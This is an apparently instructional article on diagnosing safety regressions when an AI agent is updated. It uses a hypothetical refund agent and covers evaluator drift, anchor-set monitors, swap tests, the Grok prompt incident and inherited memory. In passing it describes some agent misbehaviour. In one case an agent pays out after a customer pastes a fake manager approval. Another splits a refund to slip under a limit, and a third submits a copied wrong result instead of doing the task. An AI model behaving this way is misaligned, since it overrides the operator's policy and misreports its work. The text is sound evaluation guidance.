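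Those percentages are probably too high. A change of two runs in ten counted as reliable, but a question that both versions get right half the time would change by at least that much by chance in about half of all comparisons. Cacioli also compared the counts with those expected from shuffling the version labels, and Qwen had no more worsened questions than shuffling would produce. Still, half of the changed Llama questions moved by at least five runs in ten. Even on a question that both versions get right half the time, a change that large would happen by chance only about 4% of the time, so much of the change must be real.

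Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, found the same pattern in five updates of open models with larger gains, of 4 to 20 points in average accuracy. On a set of short programming tasks, each new version still failed between 17 and 40 tasks that its predecessor had solved. The old model's low confidence predicted regressions fairly well on multiple-choice questions, but barely better than chance on one of the two coding benchmarks. A team therefore can't reliably predict which cases an update will break and has to compare the two versions case by case.

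Neither study tested safety, and both used models far smaller than those behind most commercial agents. But nothing about safety test cases suggests that they wouldn't flip too, and checking for flips takes little effort.

One run is a poor guide to which cases really changed. For the Llama pair, Cacioli found that a quarter of the flips in a single run weren't reliable changes, and that the run missed 42% of the reliable changes. The shop could run its 22 flipped cases ten more times on each version, which would take 440 runs, little more than one pass through the suite. The team should leave the original runs out of the new count, because luck partly determined which cases flipped in them. The reruns would separate real changes from chance flips, but they wouldn't find cases that got worse but didn't flip the first time.

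### What Foundry's comparison tools compute

Microsoft Foundry does some of these calculations. In its portal, a team can pick one evaluation run as the baseline and compare others with it. Microsoft states that the comparison uses t-tests, a standard way of comparing two averages, and shows the sample size and p-value for each metric. A metric that got worse is labeled "DegradedStrong" if the p-value is at most 0.001 and "DegradedWeak" if it is between 0.001 and 0.05. Otherwise it is labeled "Inconclusive", which also covers runs with too few examples.

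The documentation doesn't say whether the t-tests are paired or whether they correct for the number of metrics. Pairing wouldn't change the shop's result, because an unpaired t-test would give a p-value of about 0.04 and a paired one about 0.01, and both mean "DegradedWeak". The correction matters more, because a team that compares a dozen metrics should expect an occasional coloured cell by chance.

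"Weak" and "strong" in the labels refer to the evidence, not the size of the drop, so a tiny decline in a huge test set can be "DegradedStrong". After an "Inconclusive" result, the candidate may still be less safe than the old version. For example, if version 8 had failed 20 cases instead of 24, an unpaired test would be inconclusive, but its interval would still include a drop of nearly five points.

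Foundry's GitHub add-on also gives a confidence interval for each metric, though Microsoft doesn't name the test it uses to compare agents. The portal can hide every row on which the runs agree, which is probably the quickest way for the shop to find its 22 flipped cases. Foundry matches results by metric name, so this works only if the shop gave the metric the same name in both runs. But if the shop gave E1 and E2 the same name, the portal could line up their scores as though they came from one evaluator.

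## Did the agent change or did the evaluator?

The shop scored version 7 with evaluator E1 and version 8 with evaluator E2, so the twelve extra failures could come from the agent, the evaluator or both. If the team kept the transcripts, it can find out which by running both evaluators on both sets and counting the failures, without running either version of the agent again.

| | Scored with E1 | Scored with E2 |
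|---|---|---|
| Version 7's transcripts | 12 | 16 |
| Version 8's transcripts | 20 | 24 |

E2 marks four more transcripts as failures than E1 in each row, where the transcripts are the same. Version 8 fails eight more cases than version 7 in each column, where the evaluator is the same. So the change of evaluator accounts for four of the twelve extra failures, and the change of agent accounts for eight.

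The agent accounts for two points of the drop, and the team has to test those two points for chance again because the earlier p-value of 0.017 came from comparing E1's verdicts with E2's. Suppose E2 grades both versions, and version 8 fails 14 cases that version 7 passed and passes 6 that version 7 failed. McNemar's test then gives a p-value of about 0.12, so chance could plausibly explain the difference. If version 8 instead fails eight new cases and improves on none, the p-value is about 0.008.

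Filling the two missing cells takes 800 judge calls. If the provider has retired E1's model, the team can still complete the E2 column, which it needs more than the E1 column, by rescoring version 7's transcripts. Rescoring requires complete transcripts, including tool calls and their results. An evaluator that checks the end state of the test environment also needs a stored copy of that state.

Running each evaluator twice on the same transcripts would also help. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Jiapeng Li, 2026), three judges regraded the same code patches with the same prompt and repeated their verdicts only 88.5% to 92.4% of the time, though changes on the providers' side may explain some of the inconsistency. At those rates, 30 to 46 verdicts would change on 400 transcripts. Many of the changes would cancel out in the total, but a gap of four failures between E1 and E2 could easily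 be noise. The patches were hard to judge, so verdicts on clear-cut refund cases should be steadier.

### Rescoring a toxicity benchmark

Rescoring has exposed an evaluator change before. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) examines the Perspective API, an online service that scores text for toxicity. Many researchers used it as their evaluator, and its maintainers sometimes updated it without telling them. In February 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored about 99,000 stored prompts that had published scores from 2020. The number scored as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, although the text was the same.

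HELM, a public benchmark, covered 37 language models and kept the toxicity scores each model received when it joined. Although the benchmark was only about six months old, rescoring the same stored outputs changed the results of 13 models and caused 24 changes of rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd.

Pozzobon and colleagues recommend rescoring a control set of texts whenever a model is added to the benchmark, and rescoring every earlier model if the control set's scores have changed. The shop could do the same whenever it scores a candidate.

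### When the effects don't add up

In the shop's grid, the switch to E2 makes the same difference to both versions. It doesn't have to. Write $F_{8,2}$ for version 8's failures under E2, and so on. The interaction

$$I = (F_{8,2} - F_{8,1}) - (F_{7,2} - F_{7,1})$$

measures how much more the switch matters for version 8 than for version 7. Here it is $(24 - 20) - (16 - 12) = 0$.

Now suppose that version 7 fails 12 cases under E1 and 13 under E2, while version 8 fails 14 and 24. The interaction is $(24 - 14) - (13 - 12) = 9$. If the team counts the evaluator change first, it attributes one extra failure to the evaluator and eleven to the agent. If it counts the agent change first, it attributes two to the agent and ten to the evaluator. Averaging the two answers would not be very useful, since the interesting fact is that E2 fails at least ten of version 8's transcripts that E1 passes.

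Perhaps version 8 has started splitting a $180 refund into two payments to stay under the $100 limit, and only E2's rubric covers this. Or perhaps it now pays legitimate refunds before explaining them, and E2 wrongly counts this as a violation. Both explanations fit the four totals, but reading the ten transcripts would probably show which is right.

Safety judges do produce grids like this. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Xinran Zhang, 2026) uses six models' responses to the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a widely used safety benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as the judge, graded the same responses under 12 wordings of its instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The table shows the share it classified as harmful under two of those wordings. One tells the judge it is an expert and asks it to check each claim, while the other gives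 it no role and asks for an overall verdict.

| Model that wrote the responses | Expert role, claim by claim | No role, overall verdict | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 15.3% | 37.5% | +22.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.5% | +13.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 5.2% | +1.3 |
| MiniMax M2 | 2.6% | 0.5% | −2.1 |

Kimi K2.5 and GPT-4.1 tie under one wording and are 12 points apart under the other. A team that measured the effect of a new rubric on one agent and subtracted it from another agent's score could therefore get a badly wrong answer.

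Small changes in phrasing also moved DeepSeek V3's rate, by up to 20 points between prompts with the same structure and the same kind of role. But most of the variation comes from copyright requests, which make up a quarter of the benchmark. Their harmful share moved by 39.6 points across the 12 wordings, while no other category moved by more than 5.4 points. A refund agent's score is probably steadier than DeepSeek V3's, although even 5.4 points is more than the shop's total drop.

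### Which evaluator is right

Zhang had no human labels and so can't say which of the 12 wordings is the most accurate. The shop's grid also lacks human labels, so the four failures that E2 adds may be false alarms or real violations that E1 missed. If they are real, version 7's 97% score overstated its safety.

The team also can't assume that the newer evaluator is better. One of the upgrades that Zhang and Yang tested made a judge nearly useless on research proposals. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared judges with labelled data and found no reliable gain between neighbouring releases of the MiniMax models. Accuracy differed by at most 2.2 points, and none of the nine tests was significant. But moving from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size raised accuracy substantially, from 46% to 62% on one dataset.

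So people have to read some transcripts. To find out which evaluator is more accurate, they need to read only those on which E1 and E2 disagree, because on the others both are right or both are wrong. For the shop, that might be about a dozen. The reviewers shouldn't know which evaluator failed which transcript, or which agent version produced it.

Both evaluators may have missed the same violations, so the reviewers also need to check a random sample of the transcripts that both passed before they can estimate how many violations each version actually commits. The team can also keep a varied selection of the labelled transcripts as an anchor set for later checks on the judge.

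### An alarm for the judge

In live monitoring, the agent's inputs change as well. If the live safety score falls, the agent may have got worse, customers may have started making riskier requests, or the judge's provider may have changed the judge model. *Who Drifted* (Yitao Li, 2026) proposes a way to separate changes in the judge from the other causes while the monitor runs.

In Li's setup, a cheap judge scores every new item, such as an answer from an assistant, and a stronger, more expensive judge scores a sample of them. A monitor combines the two and raises a system alarm if the scores on some quality and topic fall more than 0.05 below their healthy average. All scores run from 0 to 1. The stronger judge serves as the reference, so if it becomes stricter, the monitor may report a decline that never happened. A second monitor therefore watches the stronger judge with an anchor set:

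1. Before monitoring starts, the team sets aside items with human scores. The main experiments use 200. Neither the items nor the human scores change afterwards.
2. The judge scores every anchor, and the team records how far its scores are from the human ones on average. This is the baseline gap.
3. Once for every five new items, the monitor draws an anchor at random and has the current judge score it again.
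4. If the judge gives the anchor a score $y$ and the human score is $h$, the gap statistic is $g = (y - h + 1)/2$. It equals 0.5 when the two agree and is lower when the judge is stricter than the human.

The baseline $q$ is the average of $g$ before monitoring begins. This works even if a judge's judgments differ from people's, because a judge that has always been a little harsh has a baseline below 0.5.

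The evidence then builds up like winnings from bets. The monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets that the judge has become stricter. It must choose the size of its bet, $\lambda_i$, before it sees the next anchor score. It then multiplies its money by

$$e_i = 1 + \lambda_i\,(q - g_i).$$

The bet gains money when the gap is below the baseline and loses money when it is above. A separate bet with the sign reversed tests whether the judge has become more lenient.

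If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair and the money doesn't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance of it ever reaching 100 units is then at most 1%, however long the betting goes on. With five qualities to score and two directions for each, there are ten bets, so an alarm at 100 units keeps the total risk of a false alarm to 10% or less.

A change in the judge, by contrast, makes the money grow quickly. Suppose the baseline is 0.5 and the judge starts marking everything 0.2 lower, so $g$ falls to 0.4. With $\lambda = 1$, the money grows by 10% per anchor and passes 100 units after 49 anchors, or about 245 new items. Real gaps vary from anchor to anchor, so the growth would be less steady.

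The verdict depends on when the two alarms go off. After a system alarm, the team waits for a guard window of $W$ more items in case the anchors show that the judge has changed.

| Alarms | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Neither alarm goes off | none |
| The anchor alarm goes off, alone or no later than $W$ items after the system alarm | judge |
| The system alarm goes off and no anchor alarm comes by the end of the guard window | system |

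The anchors' average gap depends only on the fixed items, their human scores and the current judge, so only a change in the judge can shift it. Even if the agent started paying every refund requested, the gap would stay the same. If the agent changes and the judge doesn't, the probability of a "judge" verdict is therefore at most 10%, however long the guard window is.

There is no such guarantee in the other direction. A stricter judge also lowers the scores of new items, which can set off the system alarm. If the system alarm goes off more than $W$ items before the anchor alarm, the verdict is wrong, so Li describes attribution as a race between the two. More anchors, more frequent rescoring and a longer guard window all make it more likely that the anchor alarm goes off in time.

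A "system" verdict can also reflect any change in the new items, not just a change in the agent. If customers disputed larger refunds one week, the verdict could be "system" even if the agent were identical. To rule that out, the shop would have to run the old and new versions at the same time on similar traffic, as in a canary release.

### How the method performed

Li tested the method on two public datasets with human ratings, one containing answers from AI assistants and the other summaries of Reddit posts. Each simulated stream had 1,200 items, and any change came at item 300. In one test, the judge switched from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash. In another, the model stayed the same but got a stricter prompt, with an instruction to choose the lower score when in doubt.

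| Test | Assistant answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| New judge model, verdict "judge" | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Stricter prompt, verdict "judge", guard window of 50 items | 91 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
| Stricter prompt, verdict "judge", guard window of 300 items | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Only the system got worse, verdict "system" | 41 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| Nothing changed, verdict "judge" | 2 of 60 | 2 of 60 |

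The 60 out of 60 is less impressive than it looks, because the new model was more lenient and the system monitor responds only to falling scores, so it was very unlikely to flag the system. In a separate comparison, the same anchors detected 97% of these changes, presumably because that figure excludes two alarms from before the switch. Detection was also slow, with a typical delay of about 500 items. With 50 anchors and one rescoring per 20 items, the method detected the new model in only 4 of 60 runs.

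The stricter prompt is a better test because it really did push the system monitor towards a false alarm. Extending the guard window from 50 to 300 items cut the wrong "system" verdicts on assistant answers from 29 to 10, and it cost little except time. (For summaries, the paper's text claims 240 correct verdicts out of 240, but its table has 120 runs.)

Using too few anchors can make the method wrong as well as slow. In another test, with an artificially harsh judge, 50 anchors and one rescoring per 20 items, the method attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 runs in which only the judge had changed. A team in that position might have rolled back a healthy agent. The setup that worked cost about 64% as much as having the stronger judge score everything.

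### False alarms from repeated checks

A simpler approach is to compare the judge's recent anchor gaps with the baseline using an ordinary z-test, repeated as new scores arrive. Li tried this on the same anchor scores, with a 5% significance level and a new test after every score. The test raised a false alarm on 75% of the assistant-answer streams in which nothing had changed, and on 67% of such summary streams. In runs where the judge did change, 16 of 60 alarms came before the change.

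The test is sound on its own, but repeating it raises the risk of a false alarm, just as testing many categories does. With 30 independent nightly tests, the probability of at least one false alarm would be about 79%. Tests on a rolling window share most of their data, so the risk grows more slowly, but it still grows. The betting method avoids this problem because its 10% limit covers all the checks together, so the team can check as often as it likes.

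An older change detector, Page–Hinkley, also kept false alarms low after Li set its threshold on streams with no change. But it detected the more lenient judge in only 8% of the assistant-answer runs and 40% of the summary runs. The paper calls the rolling z-test the industry default without citing a survey, so it is unclear how many teams have this problem.

### When the agent and the judge change together

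In half of the 120 stricter-prompt runs, the system got worse at the same time as the judge changed. If both alarms go off within the guard window, the method is designed to return "judge", and Li counts that verdict as correct. Of the 110 correct verdicts on assistant answers, 53 came from runs with a real decline in the system. A team that took "judge" to mean that its agent was fine would have missed all 53 declines.

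Li interprets a "judge" verdict more carefully, as meaning that the team can't trust the system alarm until it has established a new baseline for the judge. Meanwhile, the shop could have the current judge score stored transcripts from before and after the alarm. This is again a column of the grid, with the same evaluator for both periods.

The experiments also replay stored scores, so an unchanged judge always gives an anchor the same score. A real judge's scores would vary, so its baseline would be an estimate. If the estimate were slightly off, the bets would no longer be quite fair, and the risk of a false alarm could exceed 10% in a monitor that ran for long enough. Scoring each anchor several times before monitoring starts would reduce this problem.

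Human labels can also go out of date. If the shop raised its refund limit to $150, a judge's scores under the new rubric would correctly differ from some of the old labels, which could set off the anchor alarm. Because the anchor monitor pools all topics, it would be slow to detect a change in the judge that affected only, say, medical questions.

None of this tests a safety judge. Li's human ratings cover qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and coherence, where a change in the judge can move many scores at once. Safety verdicts are often a plain pass or fail, and most transcripts pass under any reasonable judge. In the shop's grid, switching to E2 adds four failures in 400, which shifts the average score by 0.01. The new Gemini judge shifted the score for the most affected quality by 0.07, and detecting that still took about 500 items, so the shop's monitor would probably miss the switch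 to E2.

Filling the anchor set with borderline cases should make it more sensitive to changes in the evaluator, because verdicts on those cases are the most likely to flip. But the set would be a poor guide to the size of the effect on ordinary traffic, as Zhang and Yang's anchors overstated Gemma's shift.

### An unchanged judge can still favour one version

Both the grid and the anchors leave a gap, because a judge that hasn't changed can still make different mistakes on different agents. Suppose the judge catches a share $h_7$ of version 7's violations and wrongly fails a share $f_7$ of its harmless transcripts, with $h_8$ and $f_8$ for version 8. If $v_7$ and $v_8$ are the true violation rates, the reported failure rates $r_7$ and $r_8$ differ by

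$$r_8 - r_7 = (h_7 - f_7)(v_8 - v_7) + (h_8 - h_7)\,v_8 + (f_8 - f_7)(1 - v_8).$$

This is Jiapeng Li's formula, rewritten for failures. If the judge is equally accurate on both versions, and better than guessing, only the first term remains. The reported difference then has the right sign but is usually too small. But if E2 wrongly fails 1% of version 7's harmless transcripts and 3% of version 8's, the last term adds nearly two points, almost as much as the drop attributed to the agent in the grid.

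Anchors can't be used to detect this because they contain no output from version 8. Jiapeng Li writes that anchors certify "the stability of the judge, not its validity on the outputs being compared".

The paper measures the problem on 35 coding agents that tried to fix the same 250 software bugs. Tests showed which fixes worked, and three judges graded the fixes without seeing the test results. Across 20 pairs of old and new versions, the judges overstated the newer version's gain by 2.8 points on average. They were also more likely to accept a failed fix if it came from a stronger agent. If safety judges behave similarly, a more capable candidate could look safer than it is. These judges were unusually bad at spotting failures, though, typically accepting 40% to 66% of them. The effect on comparisons was milder for web-browsing agents, where experts provided the labels.

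The paper's customer-service test is closer to the shop's case. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet handled retail requests, and a check of the final database showed that GPT-4o succeeded 9 points less often. One of the four judges, GPT-6 Sol, put GPT-4o almost 18 points ahead. The store's policy told agents not to call a tool and write to the customer in the same turn, a rule the database check didn't cover. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, and when the judge rejected work that Claude had completed successfully, it cited the rule almost a third of the time.

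So the judge's grade had some basis, because it was grading compliance with a policy that Claude had broken. The shop's reviewers could have the same problem if they label only whether the right customer got the right refund while E2 also grades procedure. They need to use the same rubric as the evaluator they are checking.

The judge's errors may be even larger in adversarial safety tests. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked judges against 6,442 human-verified samples and found that on average they did only slightly better than chance. An apparent rise in successful attacks may therefore mean only that a new attack produces text that judges wrongly label as harmful.

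Correcting version 8's score using the judge's errors measured on version 7 can make the comparison worse. When Jiapeng Li tried this with the coding agents, the comparison got worse in 59 of 60 cases, and the average error rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points. The error rose partly because the correction divides by $h_7 - f_7$, which is small for a weak judge.

The paper instead favours labelling both versions' current outputs on the same randomly chosen cases. With 80 cases, the 95% interval for the difference between two coding agents was about 15 points wide, and adding the judge's verdicts narrowed it by only 5%. An audit of that size could detect a reversal like GPT-6 Sol's, but it couldn't confirm or rule out a two-point drop. The shop would do better to label all 40 transcripts that E2 failed, 16 from version 7 and 24 from version 8, and then a random sample of the 760 that E2 passed.

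## Was it the model, the prompt or another part of the agent?

Even when E1 grades both versions, version 8 fails eight more cases than version 7. Version 8 has a new model and a reworded system prompt, and the fix depends on which of them caused the extra failures. The shop can restore the old wording in an afternoon, but going back to the old model may mean giving up an upgrade it wanted for other reasons.

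### The swap test

A swap test changes one component and keeps everything else the same, including the test cases and the evaluator. If two components changed, there are four combinations to test. Suppose the shop runs each of its 400 cases ten times on every combination, and E1 grades all 16,000 runs.

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 120 failures (3.0%) | 125 failures (3.1%) |
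| New model | 130 failures (3.3%) | 200 failures (5.0%) |

Version 8 has 80 more failures than version 7. The new model alone adds 10 and the new prompt alone adds 5, which leaves 65 failures that appear only when the agent has both. This is the same interaction that the team calculated for the agent and the evaluator:

$$I = 200 - 130 - 125 + 120 = 65.$$

So the drop here can't be attributed to the model alone or the prompt alone. Restoring the old prompt would remove 70 of the 80 extra failures, and restoring the old model would remove 75. Those numbers add up to more than 80 because undoing either change also removes the 65 failures that need both changes. The team only has to undo one, and it would probably keep the new model and restore the old prompt or write another. If it restored the old prompt, the 10 remaining extra failures would be far too few to distinguish from chance.

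For example, the new prompt might tell the agent to respect a manager's approval. The old model would still check the customer's identity before paying, but the new model follows instructions more literally and would accept the note that the customer pasted in. A team that tested each change separately against version 7 would have approved both. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o similarly combined changes that had looked beneficial individually.

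The team should run all four combinations during the same period, in mixed order. If it reused last month's results for version 7, a change on the provider's servers since then could look like an effect of the new prompt. Each case took six seconds in Maiorano's study of the marketing assistant. At that rate, 16,000 runs would take almost 27 hours one after another, though a team can run many of them in parallel.

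### How uncertain the 65 is

The 4,000 runs on each combination are not 4,000 independent pieces of evidence, because they repeat the same 400 cases. For example, this invented pattern fits all four totals:

- Twelve cases fail every run on all four combinations.
- One case fails every run with the new model, whichever prompt it has.
- One case fails half its runs with the new prompt and the old model, and all its runs with both changes.
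- Six cases fail every run with both changes and never fail otherwise.

Nearly all of the 65 failures then come from six cases, so the team has to compute its intervals by resampling cases. It draws 400 cases at random from the original 400, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some come up more than once and others not at all. It includes all 40 runs of a case each time that case is drawn. The team then recalculates the difference between the combinations, repeats the procedure a few thousand times and uses the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

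For the rise of 80 failures, this gives an interval of about 30 to 140. Treating the runs as independent would give 46 to 114, which is much too narrow. For the figure of 65, the interval is about 20 to 120, so the combination very likely does some harm, but the exact amount is very uncertain. To narrow the interval, the team would need more cases of the same kind.

### Tools, retrieval, memory and serving settings

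The same method works for other parts of the agent if the team can still run the old versions of those parts.

| Component | What the team has to keep | What it can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | old definitions, permissions and recorded responses | the new agent with old and new tools |
| Retrieval | a frozen copy of the document index | the new agent with old and new documents |
| Memory | a copy of the memory store, restored before each run | the same agent with no memory, its own memory and the old version's memory |
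| Serving settings | temperature, reasoning effort, context limit and choice of provider | the same agent with one setting changed |
| Surrounding software | the old build | the new model in the old and new builds |

Swapping a tool can also change the prompt, because the model reads each tool's description. The team can separate the effect of the description from that of the code by testing the new description with the old code. If the test replays recorded tool responses, it will have none for calls that the old version never made, so it needs a simulated tool to answer them.

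### Searching among many changes

Eight changes can be combined in $2^8 = 256$ ways, and running the shop's suite once on each combination would take 102,400 runs. A team can usually find the cause with far fewer runs.

One shortcut is to start from the candidate and undo one change at a time, which takes eight tests. This is better than adding changes to the production version one at a time. In the shop's grid, adding the changes separately adds 10 and 5 failures, which looks harmless, while undoing them separately removes 70 and 75. But undoing changes separately can also miss a cause. If either of two changes can produce the same failure on its own, undoing only one of them has no effect. A team that can run sixteen tests should do it both ways.

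Splitting the changes into halves takes fewer tests. Suppose that changes 2 and 7 are harmful only together:

1. The team tests changes 1 to 4 without the others, then changes 5 to 8 without the others. Both agents do fine, so the failures must need something from each half.
2. It keeps changes 5 to 8 and adds 1 and 2, and the failures return. With only change 1 added, they don't, so change 2 is necessary.
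3. It keeps change 2 and adds 5 and 6, and the agent does fine. With 7 added instead, the failures return.

That requires testing six of the 256 combinations. Programmers call a systematic version of this search delta debugging, and use it to find which edits broke a program. An agent's behaviour varies from run to run, so each combination needs enough runs to avoid being misled by chance. The shop could run only the eight cases that got worse, ten times each, which would take 80 runs per combination instead of 4,000. It should then run the full suite on the repaired agent, because a fix for those eight cases could break others.

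If many changes each do a little harm, a fractional factorial design works better than halving. It can test eight changes with 16 combinations, chosen so that each change is present in half of them and its average effect can be separated from the joint effect of any two changes. Some joint effects can't be separated from each other, though, so a suspicious pair would still need its own swap test. Some combinations may not work, for instance if the new prompt refers to a tool that the old version doesn't have.

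### Prompt lines in Grok and Claude Code

In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, began posting antisemitic replies and calling itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update to code upstream of the bot added old instructions to its prompt at about 11 p.m. on July 7. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. xAI then ran ablations, which are tests that remove parts of a system to see what each contributes, and traced the replies to three lines. These told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging.

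*groks instructies* reproduces the full statement, which lists eleven added instructions, so the ablations ruled out eight. xAI attributes the harm partly to the posts Grok was answering, since instructions to match their tone led it to echo extremist threads. The same prompt might have done well on a test suite of polite questions. After deleting the instructions, xAI sensibly checked the fix by simulating the threads that had triggered the bad replies.

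This is good evidence that a few lines of prompt can make an agent behave badly without any change to the model. But the account comes from xAI itself and gives no failure rates. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it took all three lines to cause the harm or just one.

It also shows why a team should record the prompt its system actually sends. In an addition to his post on Grok 4, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison noted that the lines xAI blamed weren't in the system prompts it had published on GitHub (Willison, 2025). Comparing the published prompts would not have revealed them.

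A few days later xAI described a retrieval problem. Willison reports that Grok 4 has no surname, so when someone asked for one, it searched the web and found the MechaHitler meme. xAI dealt with this by changing the prompt, though the easiest component to repair may not be the one that caused the fault.

Anthropic released the line limiting message length in Claude Code's system prompt alongside a new model, Opus 4.7, so either could have caused the complaints that followed. In Anthropic's ablations of the prompt, the line lowered the score on one evaluation by 3% with both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6, so a team could have found the problem by testing the prompt on the old model. Anthropic doesn't report how many evaluations it ran, so chance may explain part of the drop. It now plans to run ablations on every change to Claude Code's system prompt and to limit instructions meant for one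 model to that model.

### Inherited memory

When an agent with memory switches to a new model, the new model inherits the old one's notes and transcripts and may imitate them.

Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, tested this on shopping, travel planning and web search. Each task was a series of sessions in which later steps depended on earlier ones. They replaced the model a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through, kept the surrounding software the same, and had the new model continue with the old model's history. For comparison, they also had the new model do the whole series from the start.

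Weaker models generally did better with a stronger model's history, and stronger models did worse with a weaker model's. In web shopping, Qwen3.5-4B scored about 35 percentage points higher when given the history of the larger Qwen3.5-27B. In one example, the smaller model usually typed short product searches and bought the wrong item, but with the larger model's detailed searches in its history, it wrote detailed searches and bought the right item.

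To measure how far a habit had spread, Choi and colleagues compared the average $v$ of some behaviour, such as the number of words in a search, under three conditions. For a new model $Y$ that inherits history from an old model $X$,

$$\pi = \frac{v_{X \to Y} - v_Y}{v_X - v_Y},$$

where $v_X$ and $v_Y$ are the models' averages with their own histories and $v_{X \to Y}$ is the new model's average with the inherited one. A value of 0 means that the new model kept its own habit, and 1 means that it fully adopted the old model's. When the larger Qwen model inherited the smaller one's shopping history, it mentioned the budget and checked its work almost as rarely as the smaller model did.

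The imitation could merely reflect the old model's mistakes, such as a wrong purchase that spoils the next session. Choi and colleagues therefore also analysed just the pairs of runs in which the earlier sessions had gone equally well or badly. The correlation between the gap in the two models' abilities and the change in the new model's score fell only from 0.93 to 0.91. Part of that correlation arises because both quantities subtract the same baseline score. The paper also doesn't establish that copying the old model's habits caused the changes in performance. Still, the effects were large, and the shifts in behaviour were consistent with them.

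Summarising the history reduced the imitation. When the larger Qwen model inherited the smaller one's history, it scored an average of 23.7 with the raw history and 29.9 with summaries, which was still lower than with its own history. When the smaller model inherited the larger one's history, summaries cut its score from 28.6 to 14.7 because they also removed useful examples. Wiping or summarising memory may therefore not always be the safe choice.

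The study measured task success, and nobody knows how strongly safety habits transfer. But checking before acting is a habit the shop wants in an agent that pays refunds. If the shop tests version 8 with an empty memory and then connects it to version 7's memory, it releases a combination it never tested. A rollback could cause the same problem, because version 7 would use whatever version 8 had written to memory.

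### The software around the model

The harness, the software that manages the model's tool calls, can matter as much as the model. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in several harnesses on CORE-Bench v1.1, in which an agent must reproduce results from 39 research papers by running their code.

| Harness | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
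|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent | 51.3% | 82.1% | 100% |
| OpenCode | 84.6% | 82.1% | 82.1% |
| The model maker's own harness | 94.9% | 89.7% | 92.3% |

CORE-Agent was the best harness for Opus 4.6 and by far the worst for GPT-5.4. A developer who moved from GPT-5.4 to Opus 4.6 would have gained almost 49 points in CORE-Agent and lost 2.5 in OpenCode, so the effect of changing the model depends heavily on the harness. Reasoning settings also differed in some of these comparisons, so they don't perfectly isolate the effect of the model or the harness. But GPT-5.4 had the same setting in CORE-Agent and in OpenAI's harness, Codex CLI, and it scored 44 points lower in CORE-Agent, a gap much too large to be due to chance.

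Results on individual tasks also differed when total scores were equal. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but its results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Nadgir and colleagues conclude that the effects of model and harness are "not cleanly separable". A grid can still measure the interaction between them, but it can't attribute a fixed share of the score to either one.

Serving settings had a smaller effect in this study. Lowering GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from high to medium in Codex CLI reduced the score by one task out of 39, well within chance. Anthropic also found only a slight loss when it tested the same change before making it in Claude Code, but customers noticed, and Anthropic reversed it.

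These scores all measure capability. A harness that requires approval for every payment might affect safety more predictably than CORE-Agent affects a model's ability to reproduce research, but the shop would have to test that on its own cases.

### Finding the step where behaviour diverged

A swap test shows which component matters, and transcripts can help explain why. The team compares two transcripts of the same case and looks for the first important difference, such as a missing tool call or a different refund amount. Differences in wording usually don't matter.

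In the $180 refund case, both versions might look up the order and read the policy. Version 7 then asks the customer to prove their identity, while version 8 treats the pasted note as an approval and pays. The team can test that step by restoring the conversation up to that point and running version 8 ten times each with the old and new prompts. If it pays nine times with the new prompt and once with the old one, the prompt change matters at that step. If it pays just as often with the old prompt, something earlier in the transcript may have led it to pay.

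In one CORE-Bench task, the model and the harness both contributed to a failure. The CORE-Agent harness had left broken links to the data in the working folder. Instead of repairing them, GPT-5.4 searched the web for the paper's published result and submitted a number from the wrong experiment. Opus 4.6 noticed the broken links, recreated them and finished the task. GPT-5.4 solved the task in both of the other harnesses, so it would be misleading to conclude from the totals alone that it was bad at the task.

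Reading hundreds of transcripts by hand is slow, so Nadgir and colleagues had a language model classify 56 failures by cause. CORE-Agent, the worst harness for GPT-5.4, accounted for 14 of the 18 failures in which the agent calculated the wrong quantity. Simple counts of behaviour can also help. InfoQ reports that Stella Laurenzo audited Claude Code sessions and found that the agent had shifted from researching first to editing first. It adds that Anthropic's postmortem doesn't confirm all of her claims.

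Transcripts contain only what the system recorded, and a fault may appear far from its source. Claude Code's caching bug kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning, so the agent continued without a record of why it had made its previous choices. People saw forgetfulness and odd tool calls, which could easily have looked like a weakness of the model. An unrelated change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning hid the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public build. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause.

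### Unannounced model updates

Sometimes the provider changes the model even though the team has changed nothing. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known early study of this, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, partly because the June version was less likely to follow instructions to reason step by step. GPT-3.5 got much better at the same task.

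Chen and colleagues compared versions with different dates, so their results show how much can change between versions but are weaker evidence that a provider alters a fixed version in secret. *Test Before You Deploy* nevertheless cites their research as evidence of drift without a version change. It also summarises a 2024 paper by Ma, Yang and Kästner, who found that silent updates often made existing prompts work worse and recommended regression tests and version control.

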